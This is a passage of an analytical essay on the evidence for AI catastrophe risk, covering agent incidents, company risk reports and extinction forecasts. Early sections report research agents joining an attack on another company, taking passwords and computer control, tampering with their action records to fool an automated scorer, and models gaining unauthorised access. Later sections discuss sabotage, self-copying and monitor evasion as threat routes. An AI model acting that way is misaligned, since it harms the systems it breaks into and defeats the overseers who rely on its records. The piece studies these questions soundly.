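Thorstad's comparison with the key-collecting agent left open whether an LLM acts on what it can explain. The incident provides evidence that, at least in this setting, a model can recognise a mistake and still make it. Many of these agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and then joined it, reasoning that it would help the group's research on cheating.

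The incident also partly fits the theory of instrumental convergence. The agents acquired passwords, internet access and control of other people's computers for the sake of a test score. As Cotra's scenario would predict, at least 20 percent of the agents in the sample considered tampering with the record of what they had done, and about 7 percent managed it in small trials. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were always trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

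Self-preservation explains the agents' behavior much less well. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this unless it had already given up on the score, as some had. An OpenAI researcher suggested that they did it because their training had included cooperation with other agents. If so, a detail of their training made the attack much larger.

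Although 700 agents joined the attack, the incident is closer to one or two observations than to 700. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also recruited one another. More than 90 percent of the agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours joined the attack, but most of the agents OpenAI launched never exchanged any. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that exchanged messages would be 6 percent of them.

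Wijk and colleagues could not read all of the about 1,300 transcripts themselves, as many were millions of words long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anyone drawing conclusions about extinction would need answers to all three questions.

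Newport blames OpenAI. He compares the experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will finish the course before it crashes. Much of the record supports him, since OpenAI set many impossible tasks, ran agents for days, switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and connected the agents to shared software. But negligence doesn't explain why so many agents took the opportunity it gave them, since an ordinary sorting program would not attack another company even in a careless test.

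Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four smaller incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. The cases are less alarming than OpenAI's because a model that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to think it is harming anyone. Such incidents are also hard to count. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four and missed a set of transcripts containing the other. A second search, of 481 million transcripts, found no more of similar or greater severity.

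### A risk assessment of two named models

AI companies now publish assessments of what particular models might do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Its section on misalignment covers eight ways a model could cause serious damage from inside an organisation, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding faults in code, copying itself to outside computers or distorting a government's decisions.

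The calculation has the same form as a bank's expected loss on a loan. For a given type of misalignment, Anthropic considers how likely the model is to have it, how much harm it would do, and how likely safeguards are to fail. But Anthropic uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" where the bank can use figures such as 4 percent and $9,000.

| Step in the argument | Evidence Anthropic can gather | What that evidence leaves open |
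|---|---|---|
| The models probably cannot do serious harm in secret | Tests of their ability to evade monitoring | Abilities that the tests failed to bring out |
| Severe misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice | Audits, experience with earlier models, and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave | Misalignment that appears only in rare situations or that a model conceals |
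| Safeguards would probably stop the harm | Evaluations of its monitoring | How the safeguards would perform against a long, coordinated attempt |
| The eight routes cover the main dangers | The judgement of its staff | Routes that nobody has thought of |
| Sabotage in one organisation could lead to a catastrophe | No past case | How often it would, and by what steps |

The first three rows are possible only because the program has a name, since nobody can audit "AI" or measure how often a monitor catches it. Anthropic can also measure what its models can do. On a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. This test is a clear improvement on what the company had in February, when most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models. Its conclusion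 then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

The last row is different. Anthropic treats sabotage as making a later catastrophe more likely, but it has no data on how much more likely. Suppose a model secretly weakened a year of safety research. Whether anybody died as a result would depend on which later systems relied on that research, what those systems did, and whether people noticed in time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the rest. Measuring sabotage more precisely would therefore not be enough to show how likely it is to lead to catastrophe.

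Evidence can still change the overall judgement. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and gave recent incidents in hacking tests as the reason. That is a reasonable response, but "low" has no number attached, so outsiders cannot tell whether the estimate rose by 10% or tenfold.

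The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews these documents in detail, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company behind the November system card gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". One exercise in the card asked teams to complete difficult biology tasks with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz asks what figure would have counted as too high. He still tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, and thinks the method usually leads to good decisions.

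Outside reviewers have had only partial access. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR's confidence rested partly on the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the text of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing. Reviewers working on these terms can check a company's reasoning much better than its data.

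A clean record, such as the weeks of safe use METR mentions, can put a likely upper limit on how often an event happens. If the event has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. In Anthropic's large search, 9.2 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, and none contained anything worse than the four known incidents. If each transcript was an independent trial and the search missed nothing, the rate of worse incidents is probably below about one in three million.

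That is useful information about such incidents in present models. It does not set an upper limit on the rate of catastrophes, because these models were too weak to take over the world, whatever their goals. Analysts of COMPAS could compare its scores with arrests two years later, but Anthropic has no similar outcomes to compare with its rating of "low". That rating could be badly mistaken and still look correct every year until a disaster happened.

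### From one system to the next

With every release, developers face the question of whether test results from earlier models apply to the new one. The August report described Anthropic's models as of mid-July. By 9 November the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Because the new models are closely related to the old ones, the old results are a fair guide to them, but they are a much poorer guide to a superintelligence.

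How well a test result predicts a future program's behaviour depends on what caused the result. Emergent misalignment seems to come from human text. The text used to train a language model describes many villains, and further training on deceptive code apparently makes the model more likely to act like one. The effect appears in large and small models from several families, so it will probably appear in future language models unless developers prevent it. A system that learned only from video and its own trial and error would have no fictional villains to imitate, so we should not expect the same result. The blackmail experiment may have similar limits, since Anthropic itself later attributed the behaviour mainly to stories about evil AI.

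Gaming an objective has a different cause, which would also be present in such a system. GenProg was not trained on text, and it still found the empty list. Byrnes expects brain-like systems to learn mainly from reward, so for this behavior the boat in the lagoon may be a better guide to them than any experiment on a chatbot. But the boat is evidence only that such a system would exploit a faulty reward, not that it would deceive people or try to take control.

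A more capable model could behave better or worse than today's models. It should make fewer innocent mistakes, because it understands better what its developers want. But it can also find loopholes that a weaker model would miss, and the Hugging Face agents show that understanding the purpose of a task does not always stop a model from exploiting them. More capable models may also recognise tests more easily. That would weaken the evidence from good results much more than from bad ones, since misbehaviour is still worrying when a model suspects that people are watching.

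Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August assessment that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale." This can happen even if the underlying skills improve smoothly. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and an agent must complete all of them without a mistake. If it succeeds at each step half the time, the whole plan works about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 percent per step, it works about one time in three. Someone who counted only completed plans would see almost no successes for a long while and then a rapid rise.

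Testers can get earlier warning by measuring each step separately, as biologists do with the disputed steps in the argument about mirror bacteria. This works only for steps that somebody has thought to list, and a much more capable system might find a plan with different steps.

Researchers can start testing a different design as soon as a small version exists. They could give planning systems such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 tasks with slightly faulty objectives, build larger versions, and record whether the gap between the score and the intended result grows. If the gap shrank steadily as the systems became more capable, that would be evidence for LeCun's view that this kind of program is controllable by design. If it grew, researchers would have found the fault in a fourth kind of program while the program was still too weak to do much damage.

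## Can a probability be put on harm from an unnamed program?

Anthropic rates the risk from its own models in words such as "low", but Evan Hubinger gave a number for future systems when he backed Coxon in September 2026. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, instead reported the figure as the chance without proper safeguards. If good safeguards had an even chance of arriving in time and would remove the danger, a 10 percent risk without them would be a 5 percent risk overall. On either reading, Hubinger gave a probability without specifying the program's design.

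### Where a probability can come from

People can get a probability from observed frequencies, from a model of the mechanism, or from judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider all three and conclude that only judgment is available for extinction by AI.

A frequency requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. A bank assessing a new loan can use its earlier loans. A commenter under *AI Might Kill Everyone* used mammal species, which typically last about a million years. That suggests about a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any ten years, so Hubinger's figure is about 10,000 times as high. But none of those species built a machine cleverer than itself, so we can't learn from their record what happens to a species that does.

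A model of the mechanism can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find only fragments of such a model. Some forecasts of human-level AI, for example, assume that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

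The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from below 0.01 percent (LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Yampolskiy), with Hinton at 10 to 20 percent and Christiano at 46 percent. Some of these people mean extinction and others mean any permanent loss of control, but that difference can't explain a gap this wide.

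### A sum over kinds of program

An unnamed program does not make the calculation impossible. It turns the answer into a weighted sum:

P(harm) = Σ P(kind) × P(harm | kind)

The symbol Σ means adding up the products of the two probabilities for each kind of program. The list has to cover every kind and count each only once. The invented example below assumes that somebody builds a program capable of great harm. LLM agents are themselves hybrids, so the second row covers all other hybrids.

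| Kind of program | Chance that it is this kind | Chance of harm if it is | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM agents | 0.6 | 0.05 | 3.0% |
| Other hybrids | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| Unknown designs | 0.1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 5.0% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 3.6% to 8.6% |

The whole spread of five percentage points comes from the unknown designs, although there is only a one in ten chance that the program that matters is one of them. More tests on LLM agents could change the total but would not narrow the spread. Similarly, the chance that a safety argument is flawed can matter more than the risk calculated from it.

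If a reader finds LeCun's doubts about LLMs persuasive and moves 0.2 of the weight from LLM agents to unknown designs, the total runs from 2.6 to 17.6 percent. Doubting that LLMs will lead to superintelligence therefore makes the risk more uncertain, but not necessarily lower. Newport could reasonably reply that perhaps nobody will ever build such a program. That possibility lowers both ends of the range. An even chance of it would halve the original range, to between 1.8 and 4.3 percent.

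The numbers in the formula have to be estimated separately. Experiments can inform the first row, but the range of 0 to 0.5 in the third row is a judgment about designs nobody has seen. Critics are right that little evidence supports this range, but leaving the row out would be a mistake because it amounts to setting the row's contribution at zero.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the problem into steps instead of kinds of program. He described the systems he feared by what they can do. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He then gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

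| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
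| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises yields about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He never put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

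He named no design, but his numbers depended partly on how the systems would be built. He expected the problem in the third premise to be especially hard "in a paradigm akin to current machine learning", where developers select systems for their measured behaviour without directly controlling the systems' goals. His 40 percent is therefore a rough average over the ways people might build such systems.

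Splitting the estimate into premises shows which of them new evidence affects. The progress of LLM agents since 2021 bears mainly on the first two. Treating both as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives 9.9 percent. The Hugging Face breach bears on the fourth, because the agents sought access they were not supposed to have, though they caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage.

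Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can give a result that is too high or too low. Suppose an argument has two premises, and the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true in the dangerous world and a 10 percent chance in the safe one. Averaged over both worlds, each premise has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying gives 25 percent. But the chance that both are true is 81 percent in the dangerous world and 1 percent in the safe one, which averages 41 percent. Multiplying gives too low a figure here because it leaves the second premise at 50 percent after assuming the first. If the first is true, the world is probably dangerous, and the chance of the second should rise to 82 percent.

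The error reverses if whatever makes one premise likely makes the other unlikely. For example, a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into a crackdown that prevents anything worse. If one premise always has a 90 percent chance when the other has a 10 percent chance, both are true only 9 percent of the time, so an estimate of 25 percent is far too high.

The number of premises also affects the estimate. People hesitate to call anything 99 percent likely, so a longer list tends to produce a lower estimate. Yudkowsky calls this error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith accepts the concern, but notes that a short list can hide necessary steps. He also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 percent. He admits that this is a weak check, because he already had the six premises in mind.

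Carlsmith regards the product of his six premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six being true. For instance, somebody might build such a system out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive. But he also writes that the people he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for being worried about it.

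Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, objects to using a single number for each step when people's uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. Allowing for that uncertainty, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6 percent and finds the risk more likely than not to be below 3 percent. One very low probability makes the whole product low. If the two premises in the example vary independently, the four equally likely products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their average is still 25 percent, but three of the four are below 10. A government trying to reduce expected deaths should still use the average. Bates also concludes that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk.

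### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough attempt to collect such judgments was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave 12 percent or more and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less.

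Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants could earn money by persuading one another. They find this puzzling if people were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people were looking for confirmation on questions that would not be resolved for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits the second explanation.

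The experts were also more likely to have been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI. About 42 percent of them had, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A reader who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out a more troubling result from a separate survey of the public. When the institute asked for the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage, people's answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less, because they had thought about the subject or were used to working with probabilities, but nobody had tested this on either group.

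In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that after eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

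The two groups also agreed that a very capable program would probably exist, with both giving about a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. Only some of these questions depend on the program's design.

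The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But by their own forecasts, the answer to even a top question would close only about 5 percent of the gap.

### Newer forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3 percent chance of doing so that early, and experts 8.6 percent. Yet across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between people's accuracy so far and their views on extinction. The misses on AI are a good reason to distrust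 the superforecasters' dates for AI progress, but they don't show that 0.38 percent is too low an estimate of extinction risk, since someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still judge its danger correctly.

The groups have since moved closer to agreeing on how much AI will matter. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that in spring 2026, superforecasters and experts on the institute's regular panel gave nearly identical forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. Both groups had raised their forecasts since 2025, the superforecasters by more.

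The panel then considered an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The figure is 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts made these estimates knowing the AI's abilities but not its design.

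These figures allow a rough weighted sum over speeds of progress. *Introducing LEAP*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2025, reports that the average expert gave 28 percent to slow progress by 2030, 23 percent to rapid progress, and the remaining 49 percent to something in between. If the risk in the middle case is between 2 and 10 percent, the total is between 3.8 and 7.8 percent. This sum is only an illustration, because it mixes averages with medians from different surveys, and because the question about speed asked panellists to predict the panel's own later verdict on AI progress. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out that the answers were not simple probabilities.

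Ordinary surveys of researchers give similar numbers but have their own weaknesses. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a similar question put to people arriving for a Harvard University event on the subject. Their average answer was 50.5 percent, but people who go to such events are probably more worried than most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that changing a question's wording can substantially change the answers.

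Hubinger's figure is high even compared with these. The institute's median expert gives a 5 percent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid. Hubinger gives at least a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone by about 2036. He works with unreleased models and may know things the panel doesn't. He has also made a career of trying to prevent this harm, and Carlsmith's remark about selection applies to him and his colleagues too. An outsider can't tell from the number whether inside knowledge or selection explains the difference.

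### A mathematician without a number

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician, gives no probability of extinction in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He argues instead that if mathematicians could reduce the probability by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives on average. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had sorted extinction scenarios with Critch, founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety and invited Gowers to advise it. Gowers explains that he accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had found that people who knew the subject had answered his objections long ago, and that their answers had met with further objections.

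Gowers's calculation uses only the change in the risk, so it works whether the risk is 2 percent or 40 percent. He assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5.0 to 4.9 percent. Cutting a 5 percent risk by a thousandth of itself would still save about 400,000 lives on average. It is harder to know whether a piece of mathematics has reduced the risk by either amount, so although Gowers doesn't have to estimate the danger, he still has to guess how much the mathematics would reduce it.

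### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on extinction forecasts, though not to making such forecasts as an academic exercise. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't count as one. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden companies and researchers because of a speculative danger.

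They argue that a good track record would not justify the forecasts, because it is little evidence of accuracy on rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same, except that the second reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. If the two answer different sets of questions, covering all levels of probability, it might take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to reliably score higher under a common scoring rule.

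Better-chosen questions would reveal the fault much sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 1,000 independent events, each with a true probability of one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about ten of the events should happen, but almost certainly none will. This test can't be run on extinction, because there aren't 1,000 independent extinction events to forecast, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about extinction forecasts.

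They recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. This reply is sound. It doesn't show that governments should restrict AI, but a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to act. Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) also defends giving probabilities to rare and unprecedented events, including for policy.

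Another reader raised a problem for both sides. An astronomer can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. It therefore matters whether Hubinger's 10 percent assumes that proper safeguards are missing. A policymaker needs separate estimates of the risk with and without a particular measure, which a single probability of doom doesn't provide.

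### Using an estimate that nobody can score

People can still check whether a set of extinction forecasts is consistent. For example, the chance that AI kills everyone by 2050 can't exceed the chance that it kills a tenth of humanity by then. People will also be able to check some related forecasts against what happens. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. A string of such events, or none, would be evidence about some of the steps towards a larger catastrophe.

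An estimate can also help with a decision if people first work out what would change their minds. A doctoral student whom Marcus quotes in his newsletter recommends starting there, since a probability of doom matters only for particular decisions. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a safety rule would halve its probability. If the rule costs $10 billion, it is worth adopting if the probability is above 0.2 percent. Every total in the invented example is far above that, so people can adopt the rule without settling the dispute about unknown designs.

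If the rule costs $300 billion, the threshold rises to 6 percent. That is within the range of 3.6 to 8.6 percent, so whether the rule is worth adopting now depends on the unknown designs. Suppose the two ends of the range are equally likely. Adopting the rule would then gain $5 billion on average, because it gains $130 billion if the risk is high and loses $120 billion if it is low. A government that could find out which is true before deciding would adopt the rule only if the risk is high, and would gain $65 billion on average. It should therefore be willing to pay up to the difference, $60 billion, for research that settled the question.

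This method stops working if someone treats extinction as an unlimited loss, for example by counting everyone who might ever live. Any probability above zero would then justify any expense, whether the estimate was 10 percent or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. Gowers avoids the problem by counting only people alive today, which keeps the loss finite, so the justified expense still depends on the probability.
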